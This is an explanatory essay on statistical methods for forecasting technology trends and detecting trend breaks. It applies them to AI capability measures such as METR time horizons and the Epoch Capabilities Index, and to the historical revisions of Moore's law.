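Moore's law, in the general form they tested, is that cost falls exponentially over time. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, and a variant uses the cumulative total as of the previous year. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. Of the other two, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's combines Wright's law with Goddard's, and Nordhaus's combines Wright's with Moore's.

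Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse at short lead times, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's was worse at long ones. The Nordhaus curve fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This is typical of overfitting, where a model has so many adjustable parameters that it fits noise as if it were a pattern. The risk of overfitting is a good reason to be wary of adding a bend to the trend fitted to a short series just because the fit improves.

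Moore's and Wright's laws gave similar results because cumulative production mostly grew exponentially, which makes the two nearly equivalent. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about what would happen if production suddenly sped up or slowed down. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) still describes the two laws as the best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs, and calls it an open question which is better.

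In the study by Nagy and colleagues, forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between curves. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year whichever curve they used. Using data ending in 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

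### What a two-year fit can support

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels to forecast prices in 2030. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and they estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Had they estimated the same rate from only two yearly changes, their formula would have given a chance of about 23%, even if they had known the true values of K (the volatility of the yearly changes) and θ (which determines how those changes correlate from one year to the next).

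Two yearly changes are also far too few to estimate K. More frequent measurements can improve that estimate, but not the estimate of the rate. Without them, the forecaster has to borrow a value of K from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was roughly three quarters of the rate of improvement, so faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. At high rates, however, this pattern depends on only five technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

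DNA sequencing was the fastest of the five, and its cost halved about every ten months. All three of METR's doubling times from January 2026 are shorter. Extending the pattern to METR's rates would give a K of 1.4 doublings for the fit since 2019 and 3.2 for the fit since 2024, but this goes far beyond the data, and METR's rates describe time horizons rather than costs.

Suppose, more cautiously, that K is one doubling a year. METR's fit since 2024 covers a little under two years and gives a doubling time of 88.6 days. If we treat the window as two full years, the random walk gives a 95% interval of about 66 to 134 days. For a forecast two years ahead, the 95% range extends a factor of 15 above and below the central forecast. The forecasts from METR's slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of 23 at that point, so the bottom of the range would be less than one doubling above the forecast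 from the slowest rate. If K were half a doubling a year, the range would extend only a factor of about four each way.

The formula for the error variance does not include the true rate. So for a given K, a forecaster who fitted a doubling time of 196.5 days to two years of data would have a lower forecast, but exactly the same range around it in doublings. If K is one doubling, the range extends a factor of about five each way at one year and about three at six months, compared with about two for METR's error bars on a single model.

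## Testing whether the rate has changed

Rates fitted to two periods nearly always differ a little, because each period has its own random shocks. A test for a trend break (a lasting change in the true rate) estimates how often noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data.

Suppose a technology doubled twice a year in its first five years and four times a year in the last two. Its noise is a random walk with a typical yearly shock (K) of one doubling.

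### Comparing two rates

If the older period lasts m₁ years and the recent one m₂ years, the simplest test divides the gap between the rates by its standard error:

ratio = (recent rate − older rate) / (K × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

In the example, the gap is 2 and its standard error is √(1/5 + 1/2), or 0.84, so the ratio is 2.4. If the true rate were constant, the ratio would exceed 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, and would reach 2.4 in either direction about 1.7% of the time. Most of the tests below use the square of the ratio, which is 5.7 here and exceeds the threshold of 3.84.

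This result assumes that K is known. If K were half a doubling, the square would be 23, which would be clear evidence of a change. But forecasters usually have to estimate K from the same seven yearly changes, which raises the threshold to 6.6, and the example then fails the test.

If the recent rate is compared with the rate for the whole series instead, the last two years count in both estimates, and a lucky shock in those years raises both. The technology gained 18 doublings in seven years, or 2.57 a year, so the gap shrinks to 1.43. Because the estimates share data, the standard error of the gap is √(1/2 − 1/7), or 0.60, and the ratio is again 2.4. Treating them as independent would wrongly give a standard error of √(1/2 + 1/7), or 0.80, and a ratio of only 1.8. METR's three doubling times share data in the same way, so overlapping error bars are weak evidence that the rate stayed the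 same. For the same reason, a full-series fit that agrees with a recent one does not independently confirm it.

### When the date is fixed in advance

The Chow test applies the same idea to fitted lines. The analyst names a date, fits one line to all the points and then a separate line to each side of the date. With S₁ for the sum of squared residuals from the single line, S₂ for the sum from the two lines and n for the number of points:

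F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

The second line adds two parameters, a level and a slope, for a total of four. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than expected by chance. With 17 points, the 5% threshold for F is 3.8.

The usual version of the test assumes independent, normally distributed residuals with the same spread throughout. A random walk badly violates the independence assumption, and its long swings can easily produce a false positive. Testing the changes between points, as in the running example, avoids this problem, but the analyst must then allow for uneven gaps, because a random walk's change over six months has half the variance of its change over a year. Ordinary line fitting gives every point equal weight regardless of the gaps between them, so five releases in one month count five times as much as a single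 release in a quiet year.

The date of the suspected change also has to come from outside the data. An analyst who notices a speed-up in 2024, then looks for an event that year and tests its date, has still taken the date from the data.

### When the data choose the date

In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the test statistic at every plausible date and keeping the largest value. Searching many dates makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so the ordinary threshold no longer applies. Donald Andrews worked out the right thresholds in 1993. His corrected table, in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003), gives 8.68 for one changing parameter at the 5% level, if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample. Andrews simulated the statistic on a grid of dates, which can miss peaks between them. Anatolyev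 and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the threshold directly and got 8.86. Leaving out only 10% at each end raises the threshold to 9.11 in Andrews's table and 9.32 in theirs.

The running example, at 5.7, is well below those thresholds. They assume a long series with many possible break dates, so they are rather strict for seven yearly changes with only six possible dates. For a search over six dates with a known K, the threshold is roughly 6.5, which the example still doesn't reach. The same data can therefore show a significant break or none, depending on whether the forecaster had a reason to pick the date beforehand.

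The searched test also raises too many false alarms in small samples. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, applied it to a seven-parameter forecasting model of US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Andrews's theory gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated data with no break, ran the same search on each simulated series and counted how often it produced a statistic as large as the original. This gave a p-value of 0.106, even with about 200 observations rather than 17. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, attribute the test's poor performance with Andrews's thresholds to strong persistence in the data and changes in the size of the noise. They also recommend simulation, using a method that allows the size of the noise to vary.

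The search is worst at detecting recent changes, which matter most to forecasters. It leaves out the last 15% of the sample, and Hansen notes that the test has little power against breaks near the end. Andrews devised a separate test for late breaks, which compares the residuals of the last few points with those of every earlier run of the same length. With 14 earlier points and a run of three, there are only 12 earlier runs to compare, so the p-value moves in steps of about eight percentage points.

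Even when a trend has a break, the date of the break can be very uncertain. For the GDP model, the best estimate was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another, designed to be reliable for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate.

### Several breaks, and two kinds of noise

If growth speeds up and then returns to its old pace, a search for a single break may miss both changes. Bai and Perron's methods find the set of break dates that minimizes the total squared residuals, and test whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, advise against adding breaks until one fails the test, because that can stop too early. They recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and consider a maximum of five sufficient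 for most purposes. Five breaks would divide 17 points into six segments averaging fewer than three points each, so it is hardly practical to test for more than one or two breaks in a short frontier series.

Their standard theory also assumes that the noise is not a random walk. *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component* describes a test with about the same false-alarm rate whether shocks are temporary or permanent. The test estimates how much of each shock persists and, if the estimate is close enough to 100%, treats the noise as a random walk. This is sensible with a few hundred observations, but 17 points give a very poor estimate of persistence.

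### Comparing a line, a bend and a curve

Information criteria rank models by how well they fit, with a penalty for each parameter. For a model with k parameters and a sum of squared residuals S:

AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

Lower is better. With 17 points, an extra parameter costs 2 under AIC and 2.8 under BIC.

Unlike the tests above, these criteria can compare a bent line with a steadily steepening curve such as

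y = a + b × t + c × t²

whose rate at time t is b + 2ct. The difference is important for a forecast, because a bent line has a constant rate after the bend, while the curve's rate keeps rising. On a short series they can look nearly identical.

Both criteria, in this form, assume independent residuals. They also count a searched break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates improves the fit more than one parameter usually would. AIC penalizes extra parameters too little on short series, and the standard correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). Both criteria only rank the models being compared, so the top-ranked model may still be a poor one.

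### A jump or a steeper slope

A technology can also make a one-off jump in level and then continue at its old rate. In the running example, the last two years brought four more doublings than the old rate would have. Either a lasting change to 4 doublings a year or a single advance worth four doublings would explain that. The test of two rates uses only the total gain in each period, so it gives 2.4 either way.

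Over the next five years, a lasting rate of 4 doublings a year would bring 20 doublings and a return to the old rate of 2 would bring 10, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,000. To tell a one-time jump from a change of slope, the forecaster has to measure the rate using only points after the suspected jump. That takes time, because the first few points provide almost no evidence.

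### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural zero, so progress is measured in points per year instead of doublings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

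The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after. The only alternative tested was a single straight line, which had an AIC of 48.8 against 43.6 for the bend and a BIC of 50.4 against 47.0. The AIC gap favours the bend by about 13 to 1, or about 4 to 1 with the correction for short series.

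Epoch AI checked this by randomly resampling the data 2,000 times. The bend scored better than the straight line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. A speed-up therefore looks likely, but its size and date are quite uncertain. Resampling also treats the records as independent, which they are not, since each one has to beat the last.

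The published figures also allow a rough version of Andrews's test. The improvement in fit, n × ln(S₁/S₂), is about 9.15. For a search that leaves out 10% at each end, as Epoch's did, the 5% threshold is 9.11 in Andrews's table and 9.32 in the more exact one, so the evidence for a break is borderline. The tables don't strictly apply to two joined trend lines. Their thresholds are probably too high for joined lines, because neighbouring break dates give very similar fits, and too low for a sample of 17 points.

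Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve and left that for later. It had already acknowledged in its earlier work on the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend. The 17 scores are public, so it is easy to fit a quadratic curve and a separate model with a jump in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The table compares these with Epoch's two models and extends all four to 9 June 2026.

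| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Steepening curve | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163.4 |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope throughout | 3 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 156.0 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 162.9 |

As of the end of 2025, a one-off jump of about 7 points with no change in slope fit the records about as well as the bend did. This comparison treats the date of the jump as known; counting it as a parameter would add 2 to the jump model's AIC and 2.8 to its BIC. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that reasoning models gave AI a single boost and that progress would then return to about 9 points a year.

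That became much less plausible over the next six months. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5. The bend and the curve both gave forecasts within a point of this, while the forecasts from the jump and the straight line were about six points too low. Epoch recalculates old scores as benchmark results come in, but the changes to recent records are mostly about a point or less, so they cannot explain the difference. The result provides little evidence about whether the rate is still rising, because the bend and the curve gave almost the same forecast.

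### Epoch's later tests

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight models, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each model to the earliest data, scored its predictions for the following six months, and then repeated the process, adding one observation at a time. For a forecaster, this guards against overfitting better than AIC does. Epoch also repeated the comparison with scores interpolated between releases, so that a busy period of releases would not look like fast progress.

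For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models begins with a jump and is two to three times steeper. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not commit to a precise growth rate. A fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

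Epoch AI later updated its analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, and estimated slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, about 4.7 points above the other line. This initial jump cannot be inflating the 14-point slope, because that slope comes entirely from reasoning models. Even without the first reasoning model, the records rose by about 13 points a year between December 2024 and June 2026.

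The jump may explain why the bend appeared so early. The later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models. A model that forces the lines to meet will tend to put the bend near that crossing, even if the change happened in September. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024 and takes this as evidence against reasoning as the cause, but the early date alone is only weak evidence against it.

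The post's other, stronger argument is that several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. Epoch's data support this. The older slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, whose March 2023 record barely rose for a year. A line through the nine non-reasoning records from February 2024 to February 2025 rises by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. Some of the speed-up therefore seems to have begun before September 2024, and dividing the models into two kinds probably makes the change look more clear-cut than it was.

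*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, another forum post, argues that the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, so the speed-ups in the ECI and in METR's time horizon could share a measurement error instead of confirming each other. Both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of tasks.

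### The cost of each mistake

In the running example, the rate for all seven years gives 12.9 more doublings over the next five years, and the recent rate gives 20. A forecaster who misses a real break will therefore be about 7 doublings too low on average, a factor of about 140, and one who acts on a false break will be too high by the same amount.

A 5% threshold limits false alarms to one in twenty but sets no limit on missed breaks. If the true rate had risen from 2 to 4, the fixed-date test would detect the change in data like the example's about two times in three, and the searched test less than a third of the time. The forecaster would need about two more years of data at the new rate before the expected statistic reached 8.9, just enough to pass the searched test. Failing to detect a change in a short series is therefore poor evidence that the old rate still holds.

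How much an error matters depends on the decision. A milestone ten doublings away arrives in 2.5 years at the recent rate and 3.9 years at the seven-year rate. Someone preparing for a hazard who misses a real change in the rate would be ready almost a year and a half late, which could be disastrous. If they acted on a change that hadn't happened, they would be ready that much too early, which might be a minor expense for them but might ruin a company that had borrowed to build a factory.

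## How much of the past to use, and how to combine two rates

A test for a trend break gives a yes-or-no result, but a forecaster can keep some of the older data, or keep all of it and give it less weight. A long fitting window gives a steadier rate than a short one, but it may include data from before the trend changed. The best compromise depends on how much the true rate changed, which the forecaster doesn't know.

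### When pooling all the data is better

Suppose a technology follows a random walk with a typical yearly shock of K. The record covers a older years and b recent years, and the true rate changed by Δ between them. The recent years alone give an unbiased estimate of the current rate, with a mean squared error of

K²/b

Pooling all the years reduces the noise, but a/(a + b) of the data now comes from the old rate. On average the estimate misses by that share of Δ, and its mean squared error is

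K²/(a + b) + a²Δ²/(a + b)²

The second expression is smaller than the first when

|Δ| < K × √(1/a + 1/b)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two fitted rates, so pooling gives a better estimate if the true change in rate is smaller than that standard error. In the running example (2 doublings a year for five years, then 4 a year for two years), the threshold is 0.84 doublings a year when K is 1.

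*Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) analyses the same model. It divides the forecast error into the bias from older data, the noise in the estimated rate, and the next shock, which no choice of window can remove.

The forecaster can also use part of the older data. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the best window often starts before the break. It should reach further back if the change was small, the recent period is short or the noise increased at the break. If the true change in the example were 1 doubling a year, the mean squared error would be 0.50 using the last two years, 0.44 using the last three and 0.65 using all seven. Including the third year adds some error from bias but removes more error from noise.

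The pooling rule depends on the true change, but a forecaster sees only the observed gap, which noise tends to enlarge. On average, the square of the observed gap exceeds the square of the true change by one squared standard error. Correcting for this raises the threshold to √2 standard errors, or an observed gap of 1.18 in the example. A test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, so a forecaster who pools the data whenever the test finds no significant change will pool in many cases where the recent data alone would probably have done better.

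### The best weight on the recent rate

A blended rate is a weighted average of the two fitted rates, with weight w on the recent one:

blended rate = w × recent rate + (1 − w) × older rate

Let D be the typical size of a rate change in comparable technologies, with increases and decreases equally likely. As an estimate of the current rate, the recent rate has a mean squared error of K²/b. The older rate has its own noise, K²/a, and is also out of date by an amount whose average square is D². The two errors are independent, so the blend has a mean squared error of

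w² × K²/b + (1 − w)² × (K²/a + D²)

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (K²/a + D²) / (K²/a + K²/b + D²)

If D is zero, the weight is b/(a + b), which is the same as pooling all the data. As D grows, the weight approaches 1 and the older data drop out. The table applies the formula to the running example.

| Typical rate change, D | Weight on recent rate | Blended rate (doublings per year) | Doubling time (days) | Years to ten doublings |
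|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 2.57 | 142 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.73 | 134 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.41 | 107 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 3.79 | 96 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 1 | 4 | 91 | 2.5 |

If two forecasters use the same data and disagree only about whether D is 0.3 or 1, they will get doubling times of 134 and 107 days. Their forecasts for five years ahead will differ by a factor of about ten.

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, apply a similar idea to regressions. They keep all the observations and weight each interval between breaks separately, which reduced forecast errors in their simulations.

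### Why D has to come from other trends

A single change gives very little information about D, the typical size of changes. In the running example, the observed gap of 2 is compatible at the 95% level with any D from about 0.3 to more than 60. Pesaran and Timmermann tested a method that estimates the size of the break and then calculates how much older data to include. It generally forecast slightly worse than dropping all data from before the estimated break, because it needs the date and size of the break, and short samples give poor estimates of both.

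The alternative is to look at how much rates have changed in other technologies, or earlier in the same one. This requires choosing whether to measure the change in doublings a year or as a fraction of the old rate. For example, Moore's 1975 revision lowered his projected rate by half a doubling a year, which was also half of his old rate. In the running example, setting D to half a doubling a year gives a doubling time of 124 days. Setting it to half of the example's old rate of 2 doublings a year gives a D of 1 and a doubling time of 107 days. The proportional measure seems more reasonable for fast-growing technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly shocks were larger in technologies that improved faster, and the same may well be true of rate changes.

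As with the Chow test, the date of the possible change has to come from outside the data. Otherwise the recent rate and its weight will probably both be too high.

### Averaging over several windows

A forecaster who has no good value for D can fit the rate over several windows and average the results. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed this for forecasting after breaks. In the running example, the six windows could cover the last two years, the last three, and so on up to all seven. If there were two doublings in each older year, the rates would range from 4 doublings a year for the shortest window to 2.57 for the longest. Their average would be 3.06, a doubling time of 119 days.

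Every window contains the two most recent years, but only the longest contains the first year. Averaging the rates across windows therefore gives older years gradually less weight, and it requires neither a break date nor an estimate of D. Averaging predicted levels instead would give almost all the influence to the fastest forecast, because the average of 2¹⁰ and 2²⁰ is about 2¹⁹.

The next table compares mean squared errors for the estimated rate in the example, with five older years, two recent years and K equal to 1.

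| True change in rate | All seven years | Average of six windows | Blend with D = 1 | Last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Window averaging is never the best choice here, but it avoids the worst errors of using all the data after a large change and of using only two years when nothing has changed.

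Pesaran and Pick calculated exact results for forecasts one period ahead from 100 periods of data, measuring errors in multiples of the variance of a single shock. With no break, averaging over windows was worse than using the whole sample by about 0.01. When the rate had changed by the size of one typical shock ten periods earlier, averaging was better by roughly a third of that variance. Compared with estimating the break date and using only later data, averaging was better by 0.11 to 0.16 for changes of up to three quarters of a shock, but worse when the change equalled a full shock. The change in the running example is twice a full shock, so the older data would do more harm.

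Their test on real data gives weaker support. They forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, and averaging over windows reduced the typical error by about 3% compared with using only data since the last detected break. But averaging was only 0.2% better than using all the data, and that difference was not statistically significant for any of the 20 indices. Weekly returns are nearly all noise, so even a perfect estimate of the average return would barely improve the forecasts. The test is therefore little guide to how well averaging would work for technologies that double every few months.

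### Discounting older data

Another option is to reduce the weight of each year by a constant factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. The latest year gets a weight of 1, the year before gets γ, then γ², and so on:

discounted rate = (latest change + γ × previous change + γ² × the one before + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

In the running example, a discount of 10% a year (γ = 0.9) gives a doubling time of 134 days, and a discount of 50% gives 104 days. Choosing the discount therefore has much the same effect as choosing D.

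Discounting suits a rate that drifts a little every year better than one that changes suddenly. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that the optimal weights for gradual change are largely those of exponential discounting. It also concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing windows or weights.

A heavy discount limits how steady the estimate can become. The noise in the discounted rate never falls below that of a simple average over (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) years, however long the record. This is 19 years for a 10% discount (γ = 0.9) and 3 years for a 50% discount (γ = 0.5). Pesaran and Pick found that performance depended mostly on γ. With γ at 0.95 per period, discounting did better than window averaging after large changes and worse after small ones. With γ at 0.99, the results were reversed.

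### Choosing the window by hindcast

A forecaster can also choose the starting date that would have given the best forecasts in the past. In Pesaran and Timmermann's version, the forecaster reserves the last quarter of the data for testing. For each possible starting date, the forecaster fits the model to the data from that date up to a given point, forecasts the next observation, and repeats this through the reserved period. The forecaster then uses the starting date with the smallest average squared error for the real forecast.

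They compared this with the other methods in simulations of 100 and 200 observations, and no method was best in every case. When there was no break, using the full sample did best, while window averaging and hindcasting without a break test were two or three per cent worse. Averaging did particularly well after a small change in the effect of a predictor. After a large change, it was better to test for a break first, because the test could then locate the break fairly accurately.

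*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports similar benefits for models that summarize many data series with a few estimated factors. In simulations with breaks or gradual changes, using the data to choose the window reduced the relative forecast error by at least 0.28 compared with using the full sample. In stable simulations, the two approaches had similar errors.

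Most AI trends don't have enough data to choose a window this way. A quarter of seven yearly changes gives only about two hindcasts. Suppose the trend in the example had doubled exactly twice in each of the first five years and four times in each of the last two. Every window would have forecast the sixth year equally badly. For the seventh, a one-year window would have been exactly right because it contained only the first fast year, so the method would choose it based on a single forecast. Monthly data would provide more hindcasts, but they would still cover the same two years of shocks. A window that predicts the next month well may also be too short for forecasts several years ahead, where errors in the rate accumulate.

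### Damped trends

The methods above settle on one rate and project it indefinitely. A damped trend lets growth slow as the lead time increases. In its standard form, growth in the h-th year ahead is

φ^h × recent rate

where φ (phi) is between 0 and 1. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the method in 1985 because ordinary trend forecasts tended to overshoot at long lead times. They tested it on the 1,001 series of the first M-competition, a forecasting contest that used mostly business and economic data. It was more accurate than an undamped trend, particularly at long lead times.

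Applied unchanged to a fast technology, damping can be too pessimistic. With a recent rate of 4 doublings a year and φ at 0.8, growth falls to 1.6 doublings by the fourth year, below the older rate of 2. The forecast can never exceed 16 further doublings, however far ahead it looks. A technology that kept up 2 doublings a year for five years gives no obvious reason to expect this. It seems more sensible to damp only the speed-up:

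rate in year h = older rate + φ^h × (recent rate − older rate)

With the same φ, this gives 15.4 doublings over five years, compared with 20 if the recent rate continues and 10 if the older rate returns immediately.

The evidence for damping is weaker for technology trends than for business data. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts overshot only slightly at long lead times. Whether a speed-up in the trend will fade is a separate question that depends on its cause, and two years of fast growth are too little data to estimate the damping parameter φ well.

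### A mixture of the two rates

If a forecaster expects a technology either to keep its new rate of 4 doublings a year or to return to 2, a blended rate of 3.4 may be a good compromise but still describe a future the forecaster considers unlikely. A probability mixture represents this situation better because it keeps both forecasts and gives each a probability, so the result shows the uncertainty about which rate applies.

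Suppose the recent rate has a 70% chance of lasting and the older one has a 30% chance of returning. The standard error is 0.71 for the recent fitted rate and 0.45 for the older one. The table ignores future shocks and compares the waiting time for ten doublings under these assumptions with the waiting time from the blend with D = 1, which gives the recent rate a weight close to 70%.

| Method | 10% chance of arrival by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
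|---|---|---|---|
| Blended rate | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Mixture | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |

The mixture and the blend have almost the same central date, but the mixture has a much longer late tail. Part of the reason is that the waiting time is the number of doublings divided by the rate. Ten doublings take 3.3 years at 3 doublings a year. Raising the rate to 4 shortens the wait by ten months, while lowering it to 2 adds 20 months. The mixture has a cluster of outcomes around 2 doublings a year, which puts a cluster of dates around five years away. The blend has just one central line, and even within its error range, rates near 3.4 are the most likely.

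The difference between the two methods matters a great deal to a company that can survive a delay of one year but not three, and hardly at all for a plan that has to work by the central date. Someone preparing for a hazard may care more about the early dates, where the methods differ by only about three months.

The 70% probability of the faster rate is a judgement that combines the chance that the rate really changed with the chance that the new rate will last. A test for a break is evidence only about the first. If the next year brought four doublings again, the probability would rise to about 92%, allowing for the uncertainty in both fitted rates.

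### Why to fix the window in advance

With so many defensible methods, an analyst can choose the one that gives the most interesting answer. Suppose the true rate never changed, and an analyst fits one trend to the last two years and another to all seven, then reports the faster rate. With K equal to 1, the reported rate will be too high by an average of 0.24 doublings a year, which adds more than one spurious doubling to a five-year forecast.

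*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a real example of how much the choice of window can matter. Zhu estimated how fast the quality-adjusted price of using AI models was falling, measured both per token, the short piece of text by which sellers charge, and per completed task. Newer reasoning models use more tokens for each task, so the two prices can move differently. To adjust for quality, Zhu ran a hedonic regression on a few months of data at a time and joined the results into an index.

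With a 7-month regression window, the original version of the paper found that prices per token fell by about 40% a year while prices per task rose by about 63%. With a 13-month window, prices per task fell faster than prices per token, by about 60% a year compared with 52%. Part of the reason for this reversal is that a longer window needs more months of data before it gives a first result, so the 13-month series for tasks covered only five monthly changes.

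Zhu had decided in advance to use the longest window for which the two series shared at least 12 points. This rule selected the 7-month window and prevented a choice based on the results, but it could not make up for the lack of data. A revised version in November 2026 withdrew the per-task result. The new estimates were +0.79 log points a year with the 7-month window and −0.48 with the 13-month one, and every interval included zero. The reversal in sign was therefore probably noise. This strengthens the case for choosing the window beforehand, because either one, reported alone, could have supported a confident claim about AI prices.

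A fixed rule can miss a real change. For example, a rule that always uses the last seven years would put the rate at 2.57 after two years of growth at 4, and would need another five years to catch up completely. A rule can also test for the wrong kind of change, as Zhu's revision shows. The August 2026 prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, so only 9 of the 295 listings from July reappeared under the same identifier. Under a rule written before the inspection, August was to be kept because newly observed models accounted for only 12% of that month's movement. Zhu excluded August anyway, because its apparent price change largely reflected the new data source. The estimated quality-adjusted fall in token prices then went from about 52% a year to 40%.

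Zhu made this decision after seeing the data, which a fixed rule is supposed to prevent. But the revised paper discloses the decision and reports the result with and without August, so readers can judge how much the decision affects it. That seems a better response to a faulty rule than following it or silently replacing it.

A fixed rule can also allow the window to change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes an example with 500 observations and a break in the middle. The method estimates the average from the last 250 observations and from all 500, then drops the longer window if the squared difference between the estimates exceeds a threshold. In the running example, a forecaster could decide beforehand to drop the seven-year fit if it differed from the two-year fit by more than two standard errors. The difference is 1.43 and two standard errors are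 1.20, so the forecaster would use the two-year fit.

The weight formula adapts more gradually. With D fixed at 1 from the start, the weight on the recent rate would be 0.55 after one year of faster growth, 0.71 after two and 0.86 after five.

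## Moore's law: how its doubling time was revised

The chip industry has restated the doubling time in Moore's law several times since 1965, and enough time has passed to see how most of these versions turned out. Gordon Moore proposed the first two, and executives at Intel, the company he co-founded, proposed the later ones.

| Date | Who | Doubling time | Rate (doublings per year) | What doubles | Basis |
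|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Gordon Moore | 1 year | 1 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | Five data points |
| 1975 | Gordon Moore | 2 years, by about 1980 | 0.5 | Components on the most complex chips | The causes of past growth |
| After 1975 | David House | 18 months | 0.67 | Performance | Two-year doubling plus faster transistors |
| 2015 | Brian Krzanich | 2.5 years | 0.4 | Transistors per generation of Intel's manufacturing process | The last two generations |
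| 2023 | Pat Gelsinger | 3 years | 0.33 | Not specified | General judgement |

### A yearly doubling based on costs

Moore's 1965 article was largely about cost. Adding components to a simple chip barely raised the cost of making it, so each component became cheaper. Past a certain point, defects ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. The number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970.

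Growth from 10 to 50 components in three years is a doubling every 15.5 months. The yearly doubling came from a second graph, which started with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with chips of 50 to 60 components in 1965. Moore therefore had two doubling times, and he extrapolated the one with the longer record. The 15.5-month figure would have given about 11,000 components in 1975 instead of 65,000. The most complex chip in his 1975 data had about 32,000, so the yearly doubling was proportionally somewhat closer.

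Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the second graph showed existing chips, plus one still in development, which Moore treated as if each had the number of components that minimized the cost per component. Moore later said that he had not expected much precision and mainly wanted to convince people that the technology had a future.

### Splitting the trend into causes

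By 1975 the data still fitted a yearly doubling fairly well. A test for a trend break would probably have found nothing, and no choice of fitting window would have pointed to a two-year doubling. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, forecast one anyway, after dividing the growth since 1959 into three factors:

growth in components = growth in chip area × growth in density from finer lines × growth from "circuit and device cleverness"

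When factors multiply, their growth rates in doublings per year add up.

| Cause | Growth, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Rate (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 times | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 times | 5.0 | 0.31 |
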